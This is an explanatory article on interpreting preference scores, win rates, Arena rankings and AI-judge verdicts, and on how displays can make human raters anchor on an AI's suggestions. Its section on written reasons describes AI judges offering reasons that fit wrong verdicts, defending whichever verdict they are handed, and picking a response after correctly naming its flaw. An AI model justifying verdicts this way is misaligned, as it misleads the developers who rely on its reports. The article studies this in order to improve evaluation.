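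Even a precisely measured repeat rate can have more than one explanation. Suppose a rater who sees every pair twice makes the same choice both times on 68 per cent of pairs. They might favour one response in every pair and choose it 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have completely settled preferences on 36 per cent of pairs and guess on the rest. Showing every pair a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, because in both the rater would give the same answer all three times on 52 per cent of pairs.

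Raters who have settled preferences on some pairs should be able to say which ones, so asking how strong each preference is could help. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, however, raters repeated even their "much better" choices only 73.9 per cent of the time.

A rater may change an answer for a good reason. A rater who learns between two sessions that 1900 wasn't a leap year should switch from A to B, and a developer who discarded the inconsistent pair would lose a correct label. Keswani and colleagues found signs that some participants had moved to simpler ways of deciding over time, while others varied without a clear pattern. They argue that a developer should follow a considered change of mind but ignore one caused by tiredness, and that a developer can't tell which has happened from the choices alone. Asking raters why they changed their answers may help.

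Consistent answers aren't always what a developer wants either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean comforting. Each could give the same answer whenever a comparison is repeated, even though the two are judging different qualities.

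## Reading preference scores, probabilities and rankings

Suppose a preference model scores response A at 2.1 and response B at 1.3. A developer's screen could show these scores, or it could show "A preferred, 69%", because the Bradley-Terry formula converts a gap of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69. If A and B were models with the same gap, A would have a win rate of about 69 per cent, a lead of 139 points on the scale used for chess ratings, and first place in a ranking of the two. These displays all describe the same difference, but a reader would probably think that 139 points is a lot and 0.8 is very little.

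### Raw scores

The difference between two preference scores is meaningful only when both responses answer the same context, and a single score means nothing by itself. Stars, green and red numbers, and bars that start at zero encourage readers to mistake a score of 2.1 for a grade and a negative score for a failing one.

A preference model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, so its training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. It could add 3 to its score for every poem without changing any prediction about which of two poems people would choose. A developer who sorts a day's responses by score to find the worst ones may therefore get responses on low-scoring topics instead. Comparing several responses to the same prompt avoids this problem.

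### "A preferred, 90%"

This label could refer to at least four different numbers:

- the probability, according to a preference model, that a person would choose A
- the share of actual raters who chose A
- the confidence that an AI judge stated in its own verdict
- the share of repeated runs, or of several judges, that favoured A

None of them is the probability that A is correct.

People can mistake a 90% preference probability for a measure of how much better response A is, especially if a bar shows nine-tenths in A's colour and one-tenth in B's. "We expect 90 of 100 raters to choose A" is longer but harder to misread.

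### How many people prefer it, and by how much

Suppose 100 raters compare response B with a copy that has one misspelt word. Perhaps 95 choose the original, although the difference hardly matters to any of them.

Suppose 100 people ask how to appeal against a parking fine, and each compares a plain explanation with one in legal language. Sixty can't follow the legal version and would miss the deadline, so the plain one is far better for them. The other 40 understand both and slightly prefer the legal one because it is more precise. The plain explanation wins only 60 per cent of the comparisons, but choosing it matters much more than correcting the typo.

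Bradley-Terry scores have the same limitation, because they come from the same percentages. The gap is 2.9 for the typo and 0.4 for the parking fine. Thurstone's full equation shows why a difference as small as a typo can produce such a large gap. Two responses that are identical apart from one word make nearly the same impression on a rater, so there is almost no random variation between them to obscure the typo. The Bradley-Terry model has no term for this similarity.

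AI judges can also choose consistently between responses that they rate almost equally. Yagubyan's two judges usually repeated their verdict on a pair, but when they scored each response separately out of 10, the scores within a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Some real differences may not have shown up in the separate scores, since the judges gave nearly every response about 9.3. The test was small, but it shows that a developer can't infer a large difference between responses from a consistent verdict.

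### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90 per cent of the verdicts it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right. To test this, a developer groups verdicts by stated confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. If 140 out of 200 verdicts (70 per cent) in the 90 per cent group are right, the judge is overconfident by 20 percentage points in that group.

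The developer first has to decide whether being right means predicting which response a rater chose or identifying the response with the correct answer. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models against raters' choices. The models trained only on helpfulness labels were well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident.

Agreement among AI judges can be a poor guide to what a human voter will choose. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a test, published by Arena in September 2026, in which twelve models judged 1,460 of Arena's English text comparisons. When all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6 per cent of the time. A display that reported such a result as "A preferred, 100%" would overstate the chance that the voter chose A by about 39 percentage points. This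 doesn't show that the judges were wrong about quality, because some voters may have picked the worse response. The test also didn't measure whether a single judge's stated confidence is accurate.

Running the same judge again doesn't measure its accuracy either. Han and Kim had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge about 500 pairs three times, and its verdict on each pair never changed. Yet its agreement with human votes was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similarly, the earlier finding that JEV's most confident verdicts stayed the same when the responses were swapped doesn't show that those verdicts were right, since a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

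Overconfidence is sometimes easy to correct. Suppose a preference model gives its favoured response a 90 per cent chance of being chosen in a set of pairs, but people choose that response only 75 per cent of the time. A probability of 90 per cent corresponds to a score gap of 2.2, and 75 per cent to a gap of 1.1, so halving every score would correct these predictions without changing which response scores higher. This works only if the model is similarly overconfident on other pairs.

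A judge can be well calibrated without being useful. If the order of responses is random, a judge that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Win rates

A win rate of 60 per cent estimates how often a model would win further comparisons of the same kind, against the same opponents and with the same judges. It does not measure how many of the model's answers are correct, because a model can win that often with mostly wrong answers if its opponents do worse.

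The precision of the estimate depends on the number of comparisons. The table shows 95 per cent intervals for the same win rate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true win rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples.

| Comparisons | Wins | 95% interval for the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% to 63% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 59% to 61% |

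If one model wins 60 of 100 comparisons against another, the two could be almost evenly matched, or the first could win more than twice as often as the second over many more comparisons. Reporting "60%" without the number of comparisons hides this uncertainty.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of comparisons a test needs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent takes 153 comparisons, and detecting one of 55 per cent takes 617.

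Many automated tests need more prompts than that, because an AI judge compares each model with one fixed opponent instead of comparing the models directly. A prompt helps to separate two models only if the judge gives them different verdicts against that opponent. On a test of 750 prompts, OpenAI's o3 beat all 21 other models on about 500. With o3 as the fixed opponent, detecting a 55 per cent win rate would take about 1,372 prompts. Even with the most informative opponent, it would take 1,012, more than the test contains.

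Xu and colleagues found that the choice of opponent also affects the ranking. When one AI judge ranked the models by their results against o3, the ranking's correlation with Arena's human ranking was 0.32. When the opponent was Qwen3 32B, a mid-ranked model, the correlation was 0.58.

### The chance of being ahead

When model A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, there is about a 98 per cent chance that it would win more than half of all such comparisons. This assumes that every true win rate was equally plausible beforehand. "A wins 60%" and "A is better, 98%" can therefore describe the same result.

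Election forecasts cause the same confusion. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52 per cent of the vote, give or take 3 points, the candidate has about a 90 per cent chance of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) found that some readers mistook a candidate's chance of winning for their share of the vote. Forecasts given as a chance of winning also made people more certain of the result. These experiments were about elections, so they don't show how often people misread AI tools. But a developer who sees "98%" next to response A could easily make the same mistake and expect nearly everyone to prefer it.

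Collecting more comparisons can increase confidence that A is ahead without increasing A's win rate. If A wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons, it is almost certainly ahead, but it still loses four in ten.

### Ratings in points

Arena multiplies its Bradley-Terry scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the same range as chess ratings. On the chess scale, a model that leads by d points has an expected win rate of:

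1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table applies this formula to five models from Arena's text ranking for 9 to 15 November 2026, as published by the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026).

| Place | Model | Points | Votes | First-placed model's expected win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 50.6% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 52.2% |
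| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 52.7% |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1485 ± 10 | 3,995 | 56% |

The first model should beat the second in about 506 of 1,000 comparisons, and the 24th in about 560 of 1,000. The 24th model would therefore win about 440 of its comparisons with the first, which is much better than its rank suggests.

These figures assume that Arena uses powers of 10, as chess ratings do, though Arena doesn't specify this in its description of the scale. If it multiplied ordinary Bradley-Terry scores by 400 without converting them to powers of 10, a lead of 4 points would mean 50.2 per cent and a lead of 41 points 52.6 per cent. Powers of 10 seem more likely, since Arena chose the scale to resemble chess ratings, but the gaps are small either way.

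The expected win rate usually counts each tie as half a win for both models, so the 50.6 per cent figure could mean 35.6 wins, 34.4 losses and 30 ties in every 100 comparisons. However, Arena doesn't offer the same options in every vote. It inserts some comparisons into ordinary chats and drops those that the user skips, so every vote it keeps from these chats is for one of the two responses. Arena also found that these users favoured the response on the left, and it corrects the scores for this.

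A bar chart can make the gaps look much larger than they are. If its axis starts at 1,480, the bar for Gemini 4 Carbon is 46 points high and the bar for Kimi K3.1 Pro is 5, so the first looks nine times as good. Starting the axis at zero wouldn't make the bar heights meaningful, because the 1,000 points Arena adds to the scores is an arbitrary number.

Points from different rankings aren't comparable. In the same week, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's web development ranking with 1838 points, 312 more than the top score in the text ranking. That gap doesn't measure a difference in quality, because the two rankings have different prompts, voters and opponents.

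### Ranks and rank intervals

ITHome reported that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place and that the top two models were tied within the margin of error. Carbon's 4-point lead over Argon has a 95 per cent interval from about −7 to 15, if the errors in their scores are independent. On that assumption, there is roughly a 76 per cent chance that Carbon has the higher true score. This is different from Carbon's expected win rate against Argon, which is 50.6 per cent.

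The first model's lead over the 24th is much more certain. The interval runs from about 27 to 55 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 54 to 58 per cent. The first model is therefore almost certainly ahead, but we should still expect it to lose more than four in ten comparisons with the 24th.

In November 2025, Arena began to show a range of possible ranks next to each model's place. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

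Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. Two other models have upper limits above 1516 (1527 and 1517), so it could rank anywhere from first to third. Kimi K3.1 Pro's interval runs from 1475 to 1495. Eight models have intervals entirely above that, so it could rank as high as ninth, although the table lists it 24th.

Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, which is a broad definition. By the same rounded figures, Claude Opus 5.5 could rank as high as third and Gemini 4 Carbon as low as third, so they count as tied. But their score intervals don't overlap, and the 19-point difference between them has an interval of about 7 to 31 points. The range of ranks is a useful warning about the 24th model, but the difference in scores is a better way to compare two particular models.

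More votes make the intervals narrower. In October, ITHome listed Gemini 4 Argon at 1525 ± 9 with 4,892 votes. By mid-November the model had about four times as many votes, and its interval was ± 5. The intervals measure only the error from a limited number of votes. They don't include the effect of voters who prefer long answers, or of companies choosing which model to enter after seeing how several candidates scored.

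### The Leaderboard Illusion

The highest of several measured scores tends to be too high. Suppose a company tests identical copies of a model under different names. The true score is 1500, and each measured score has an interval of ± 10. The highest measured score will average about 1508 with ten copies and about 1510 with 27.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some companies tested many private model variants on Arena and published only the result they preferred. The researchers analysed about 2 million comparisons and found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models were also on Arena.

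According to Willison, Arena first replied that it published a score only for the model a company released. The company still has an advantage, because it can see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

The two sides disagreed widely about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

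Chance alone would produce about LMArena's 11 points if 50 identical models each had an interval of ± 10. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants. LMArena considers such a gain legitimate, but a company that can test 27 variants has more chances to find a popular one than a company that enters a single model.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that could keep the higher score and discard the lower would benefit from the noise. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

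The gain from chance shrinks as new votes come in. If a model's score is 11 points too high by chance after 3,000 votes, less than 2 of those points remain in the combined score after another 17,000 votes. An 11-point advantage raises the expected win rate by only 1.6 percentage points, but it is nearly three times the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

Singh and colleagues had two further complaints about Arena:

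- **Access to data.** They estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2 and 20.4 per cent of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7 per cent between them. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on a test called Arena-Hard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge scores that test, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have liked the model more.
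- **Removal of models.** They found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can make scores less reliable, because the Bradley-Terry model compares models that never met through the opponents they had in common.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Starting in September 2025, it has marked the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. It also now keeps a public list of retired models. Under the September 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025), models with higher scores were more likely to appear in comparisons, but under the current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, each public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform".

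Companies may still test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before it has a score. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every result and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. The policy includes neither, so readers still can't tell how many variants a company tried before releasing the one in the table.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites this evidence to argue more broadly that preference rankings measure how persuasive typical users find responses, not how well models perform in long and consequential tasks. Private testing and unequal access to data don't show that voters reward persuasion. The claim about long tasks has better support, because about 86 per cent of the Arena votes that Han and Kim started with came from conversations with only one user message.

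### Rankings from different AI judges

A ranking can also change when a different AI judge compares the same responses. Han and Kim took 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine models from 2025, all with a human vote for one side. They had five AI judges decide each comparison with the responses shown in both orders, then ranked the models separately by each judge's verdicts and by the human votes.

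Nine models form 36 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs each judge's ranking placed in the opposite order from the voters' ranking.

| AI judge | Rank correlation with voters | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of all five | 0.78 | 4 |

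Before the experiment, Han and Kim predicted a median correlation above 0.8, but the actual median was 0.67. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

The two judges closest to the voters were cheaper models than Opus and Sonnet. Being closer to the voters doesn't make them better judges of quality. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may weigh correctness more and presentation less than casual voters do, but they didn't test this.

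More verdicts from the same judge often didn't help. Human votes showed a clear winner in 23 pairs of models, but GPT-6 Luna, acting as the judge, failed to identify that winner reliably in 16 of them, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. A win rate from such a judge can have a narrow interval and still favour the model that voters liked less.

Developers sometimes check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs, but they were both wrong on the same pair, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and agreed with the voters on only 7. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

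Luna may have done poorly because Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet could reason briefly before answering. Han and Kim also used only one version of the instructions, and they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they say were practical reasons. They recommend collecting a small set of human votes on the task in question and using it to choose the judge. For a question like the one about 1900, a developer would do better to use a set of correct answers instead, since a judge that agrees with the voters may also repeat their mistakes.

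## Showing an AI judge's verdict and reasons to people

A developer who has an AI judge compare two models on 1,000 prompts gets 1,000 verdicts, often with a paragraph of reasons for each, and has to decide which to read and whether to believe them. A good display can help people find mistakes in the responses, but it can also lead them to accept the judge's mistakes.

### LLM Comparator

Google researchers built LLM Comparator for developers who want to know why a new model won, say, 54 per cent of its comparisons with the old one. Kahng, Tenney and colleagues report in the paper *LLM Comparator* that developers had mostly been reading such results in spreadsheets. More than 1,000 people at Google used the tool in its first five months.

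A table takes up over half the screen. Each row shows a prompt, the two responses, the judge's average score and a summary of its reasons, with a colour for the model it preferred. In the main example, the judge rated each pair six times, with the responses swapped in three of the ratings to offset position effects. "A is much better" counts as 1.5 and "B is much better" as −1.5. Kahng and colleagues describe a typical scoring in which model A wins if the average is above 0.25, B wins if it is below −0.25, and anything in between is a tie. Users can move these thresholds, which changes the number of wins without changing any rating.

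The summary includes only the majority's reasons. If four of the six ratings favour A, a language model condenses those four into bullet points and leaves out the two that favour B. Users who don't click on the score to read all six will see only the case for A, and could miss an objection to a factual error, such as treating 1900 as a leap year.

The tool also highlights words in green to help users compare the responses, but it marks the words they share. For the 1900 pair, "1900", "days" and "leap year" would probably be green in both responses. The unmarked "365" would be easy to spot in response B, which is only two sentences long, but "366" would be one of many unmarked words in response A.

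Charts next to the table summarise all the pairs:

- **Win rates by type of prompt.** Users can see, for example, that a model does well on coding and badly on poetry. Each figure has a 95 per cent interval, and the tool marks those that differ clearly from an even result. With 20 types of prompt and two equally good models, about one type would get a mark by chance.
- **Common reasons.** The tool groups the judge's reasons under labels such as "is more detailed" and counts how often each one favoured A or B.
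- **Differences in the text.** The tool lists phrases that one model uses much more than the other. Users can also write their own searches, for example to count bulleted lists.

To group the reasons, the tool has a language model read a sample and suggest a few labels. It then matches each reason to any label with a similar enough meaning, and has the model suggest more labels for the reasons left over, until there are ten. When Kahng and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of models, the ten labels covered only 43 per cent of the reasons on average. The chart may therefore omit a fault that the judge rarely mentions. If "is more accurate" has a count of 80 for model A, the judge gave that reason about 80 times, but A may not have been more accurate each time.

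Kahng and colleagues give an example based on real use, with the details changed. An engineer sees that the judge often prefers her new model's answers about news because they are more up to date. The phrase list shows that the old model often wrote "I'm sorry but". She worries that the new model, which rarely apologises, is inventing news, so she contacts a colleague who studies false statements by language models. The tool helps her find the difference between the models, but she can't tell from the judge's reasons whether the news is true.

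The researchers watched six Google employees use the tool on their own evaluations, in sessions of about 45 minutes, and surveyed 26 people who had used it several times. Eighteen of those surveyed said they often or always read individual prompts and responses, and 15 said they often formed hypotheses about how the models behaved. Twenty of the 24 who answered a question about telling two models apart with confidence found the tool helpful for this. The study measured what people did and how satisfied they were, but not whether their conclusions were right. The survey also left out people who had tried the tool once and disliked it.

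Google no longer maintains the public code. The repository, *LLM Comparator* by PAIR (the Google team behind the tool), became read-only when its owner archived it on 12 February 2026. People can still copy and run the code. Google's developer page, also titled *LLM Comparator*, still presented the tool in June 2026 without mentioning the archiving.

### EvalAssist

IBM's EvalAssist has more than 700 users within the company, according to its developers (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025, *EvalAssist*). The user first writes a criterion in ordinary language, then pastes in some responses, chooses an AI judge and picks one of two modes. In direct assessment, the judge gives each response one of several grades the user has defined, such as "yes" or "no". In pairwise comparison, the judge compares every response with every other, so four responses need six comparisons, and the tool ranks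 the responses by win rate.

Before running the judge, users can enter the result they expect. The tool then shows whether the judge agreed, along with a short explanation. It also repeats each judgement with the options in a different order and shows a red warning if the result changes. Users are therefore likely to notice when a verdict differs from their own or depends on the order.

A longer paper on the same tool by Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), also called *EvalAssist*, shows how much a judge's explanation depends on the evaluation mode. A judge assessed four summaries of a news story about a dress from the film *Gone with the Wind*. In direct assessment, it failed all four and described one as "lacking accuracy, clarity, and coherence". In pairwise comparison, the same summary beat the other three, and the judge praised its "higher accuracy and clarity" in one explanation.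 Both explanations could be right, because a bad summary can still be better than the other three. But someone who read only the second would probably think the summary was good.

Ashktorab and colleagues studied 15 IBM employees who had evaluated models before. Each wrote criteria for three tasks (judging summaries, checking answers against a company document, and deciding how inclusive an office party invitation was) and did each task once in each mode. The participants ran 131 evaluations, and the order of the options affected the results in 35 per cent. The judges were Llama 3, Mixtral and Prometheus models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure may be lower for current judges.

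Some participants reworded their criterion in response to the order warning. Rewording can make a judge more consistent, but a user who keeps doing it until the warning disappears hasn't checked whether the verdict is right.

Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison and four said it depended on the task. One who preferred direct assessment pointed out that a ranking of bad outputs still has a winner. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated explanations 0.73 points more helpful in direct assessment than in pairwise comparison. That may be because the tool shows the direct assessment explanations in the results table, while users have to open the pairwise ones.

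Some participants changed the result they expected after reading the judge's explanation. One wrote that the judge was more accurate than they were and helped them find gaps in a quick assessment. Others changed the criterion or switched to another judge. All three changes can make participants and the judge agree more often. The study had no independent set of correct answers, so it can't show how often people changed their minds for the better.

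EvalAssist's latest release, version 1.0.5, came out on 28 November 2025, according to PyPI (2025), the main site for distributing Python software. PyPI Stats' *evalassist* still listed that version as the latest in June 2026. This gap is too short to conclude that IBM has stopped maintaining EvalAssist.

### Anchoring

Anchoring happens when seeing an answer first influences the one a person then gives. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. A rater who sees "A preferred" above the 1900 pair may look for strengths in response A and never check the number of days.

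The risk is that people are drawn towards a suggestion whether or not it is right. If the judge had picked B, the same tendency would have led the rater to the correct answer.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of AI suggestions on 410 paid annotators. In the main experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each excerpt. One group worked without suggestions, and three groups saw GPT-4's labels, either as a plain list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

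The table shows the average share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose for an excerpt. The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56 to 65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28 to 38% |

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 when the researchers treated the unassisted annotators' labels as correct, and 0.79 when they used labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

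GPT-4's suggestions could also change what someone concludes from the conversations. Unassisted annotators applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list applied it to 19.

The annotators don't seem to have accepted the suggestions out of carelessness. They took no less time than the unassisted group and did about as well on questions that checked whether they understood the task. They also felt more confident in their answers, so a developer who asked how sure they were would have seen no sign of a problem.

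An AI's suggestions can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labelled topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without, so that every transcript was labelled both ways. The experts agreed with 44.0 per cent of GPT-4's labels when they hadn't seen them and 71.4 per cent when they had. The increase varied from about 3 percentage points on one transcript to more than 50 on another, so four transcripts can't give a precise estimate.

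Suggestions more than doubled the experts' speed, from 96 to 225 words a minute, although they may have saved some of the time by thinking less about each paragraph.

Suggestions can also lead people to overlook what is missing. Earlier in the experiment, two of the experts drew up lists of topics with the help of GPT-4's list, and mostly grouped or removed its topics instead of adding their own. All four experts later agreed on a final list of 20 topics, five of which were missing from GPT-4's list, including policing and civil society advocacy.

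Participants in both experiments labelled single texts instead of choosing between two responses, so the results apply to AI verdicts only by analogy. People might follow a verdict less often when one response is obviously better, and more often when they can hardly tell the two apart. The figure of 81 to 87 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many raters would follow an AI judge.

Inflated scores are a problem for any test in which people see the answers they are supposed to check. Suppose an AI judge agrees with unassisted raters on 65 of 100 pairs. If raters who see its verdicts first adopt them on half of the other 35 pairs, agreement rises to about 82 of 100, even though the judge has not improved.

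### Being told what most people prefer

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a related cue, an invented majority opinion, in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They collected answers to 50 questions from 16 language models and had the models judge one another's answers in pairs. In one version, the instructions included a statement such as "85% believe that System Star is better." The researchers counted a judge as influenced if it chose the answer that the majority supposedly preferred.

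They also tested people on this cue, using 750 pairs of answers drawn from 25 questions. This task is closer to a side-by-side comparison than labelling topics. But a claim about what 85 per cent of people believe differs from a single AI system's verdict, and people may trust one more than the other. The test therefore provides direct evidence about showing raters a vote count, but applies to showing them an AI verdict only by analogy.

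Some people who choose the supposedly popular answer would have chosen it anyway, so the share who choose it doesn't by itself show how much the cue influenced them. For the AI judges, Koo and colleagues expected a rate of 25 per cent without any influence, which is how often a judge choosing at random would pick the supposedly popular answer in both orders. But a judge that ignored the cue and preferred the same answer in both orders would pick the supposedly popular one about half the time, if the cue favoured each answer equally often and stayed with the same answer when the order changed. A rate of 45 per cent would look like a strong influence compared with 25 per cent, but like no influence compared with 50 per cent.

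To measure the effect of an AI verdict, a developer could show the same pairs to three randomly assigned groups of raters. The first group would see the verdict "A", the second would see "B", and the third would see no verdict. If 70 per cent of the first group choose A, compared with 45 per cent of the second and 55 per cent of the third, then showing "A" instead of "B" raises A's share by 25 percentage points. Including pairs with known answers would also show whether the verdicts led people towards the right response or away from it.

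### What a written reason adds

An AI judge's reasons are most useful when readers can check them. If the judge writes "Response A says 1900 had 366 days, but 1900 is not divisible by 400, so it was not a leap year," readers can check the number in the response and the leap-year rule. They have nothing to look up if the judge writes "Response A is clear and thorough," which would be just as true if A had given the right number.

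A judge's reasons can fit its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues found judges whose reasons matched their verdicts although the verdicts differed from people's. In the 1900 pair, for example, a judge can justify picking A because it explains leap years and is easy to scan, or picking B because it is short and direct. Each reason supports its verdict, but neither is about the number of days.

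A reason that fits the judge's verdict would be good evidence that the verdict is right only if such reasons were much rarer when the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 70 per cent of pairs, and its reasons fit its verdict 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong. A reason that fits should raise your confidence in the verdict from 70 to only about 71 per cent. A reason that contradicts the verdict is rarer but stronger evidence, and should lower your confidence to about 54 per cent.

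A developer can test whether a judge will defend any verdict it is given by telling it that A won and asking for reasons, then telling it that B won and asking again. If the judge defends both verdicts with equal confidence, a confident defence isn't evidence that it picked the right response. The test doesn't show that the judge normally picks a winner first and finds reasons afterwards, since it may write its analysis before choosing.

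Most of EvalAssist's judges first write an assessment and then choose an answer with the assessment in view. Users see a summary of the assessment as the explanation. The judging prompt that Kahng and colleagues describe also puts the explanation before the rating. With this order, the analysis can affect the verdict, but it doesn't always. In the wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge had often described the worse response's flaw correctly and then chosen that response anyway.

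Human reasons need checking too, since people sometimes explain choices that they didn't make.

### Showing the verdict first

Showing verdicts first helps people decide what to read. One participant in Kahng and colleagues' study sorted the table by score and read the pairs that their own model had lost most clearly. They said reading them was essential because the judge isn't always right. They noticed that their model answered a coding question with code alone, while the other model added an explanation. They then filtered for coding prompts and found more examples.

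Sorting by verdict also hides some of the judge's mistakes. A developer who reads only their model's losses can find responses the judge underrated, but will miss those it overrated. If the judge wrongly prefers response A to the 1900 question, that mistake will be among A's wins, which a developer searching for A's faults has little reason to read. Reading a random sample of pairs as well would give the developer some chance of finding it.

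The main drawback of showing the verdict first is anchoring, where people's own judgments shift toward the verdict they have seen. The experiments on labelling suggest that this effect could be large, and the one with experts suggests that the time saved could be large too. Showing the verdict first is therefore better suited to looking for patterns than to checking the judge's accuracy.

### Showing the verdict after a choice

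Another participant in Kahng and colleagues' study hid the score column and tried to predict the judge's scores before looking at them. A display could similarly hide the verdict until the user has chosen a response. It should ask which response the user thinks is better, though, because predicting the judge's choice is a different task.

If raters choose a response before they see the judge's verdict, the verdict can't influence that choice, and any disagreement marks a pair worth rereading. EvalAssist partly supports this with a box for expected results, but filling it in is optional and users can change their answer later. A developer who wants to measure the judge's accuracy should keep the rater's answers from both before and after seeing the verdict. Suppose a rater and a judge agree on 70 of 100 pairs, and the rater then adopts the judge's verdict on 12 more. The labels may have improved,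 but the judge's score should still be 70.

This method requires the rater to read every pair in full before getting any help. It also misses errors that the rater and the judge share. A rater who knows only the four-year rule and a judge that favours long answers would both choose 366 days, and the display would show that they agree.

The evidence for this display is mostly indirect. Schroeder and colleagues showed that the labels people give before they see suggestions can differ greatly from those given afterwards, but their experiment didn't test revealing the suggestions after a first answer.

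### Showing reasons without a verdict

A display could show the judge's observations without its verdict. For the 1900 pair, it might show that the responses give different numbers of days and that only one mentions the rule for years divisible by 400. A rater who had skimmed both responses would then know what to check. Raters could also use accurate observations from a judge whose verdict was wrong, such as the correctly described flaws that Jeong and colleagues found.

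Simple counts and searches can help people find errors in the same way. One participant in Kahng and colleagues' study noticed a type of prompt with an unusually high win rate and a group of reasons about conciseness. Counting the words in each response revealed several that were irrelevant and only one or two words long. Another participant searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to find prompts that a model had refused to answer, then judged whether each refusal was justified. Both participants could check what they found by reading the responses.

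Even if the verdict is hidden, a list of three faults for B and one for A strongly suggests that the judge preferred A. Raters may also stop looking for other faults once they have checked the ones listed, much as the experts in Choi and colleagues' study added few topics to those GPT-4 had suggested. None of these studies compared reasons alone with reasons plus a verdict, so it is unclear how much hiding the verdict would reduce anchoring.

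### Applying criteria that people write

With EvalAssist, a person decides what counts as better and the judge applies that standard to every response. Because the standard is visible, colleagues can debate it before anyone relies on the results, and they may disagree about a lot. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked participants to judge whether an invitation was inclusive, some required it to mention many cultures' holidays, others required it to mention none, and one wanted any gifts to cost no more than $40.

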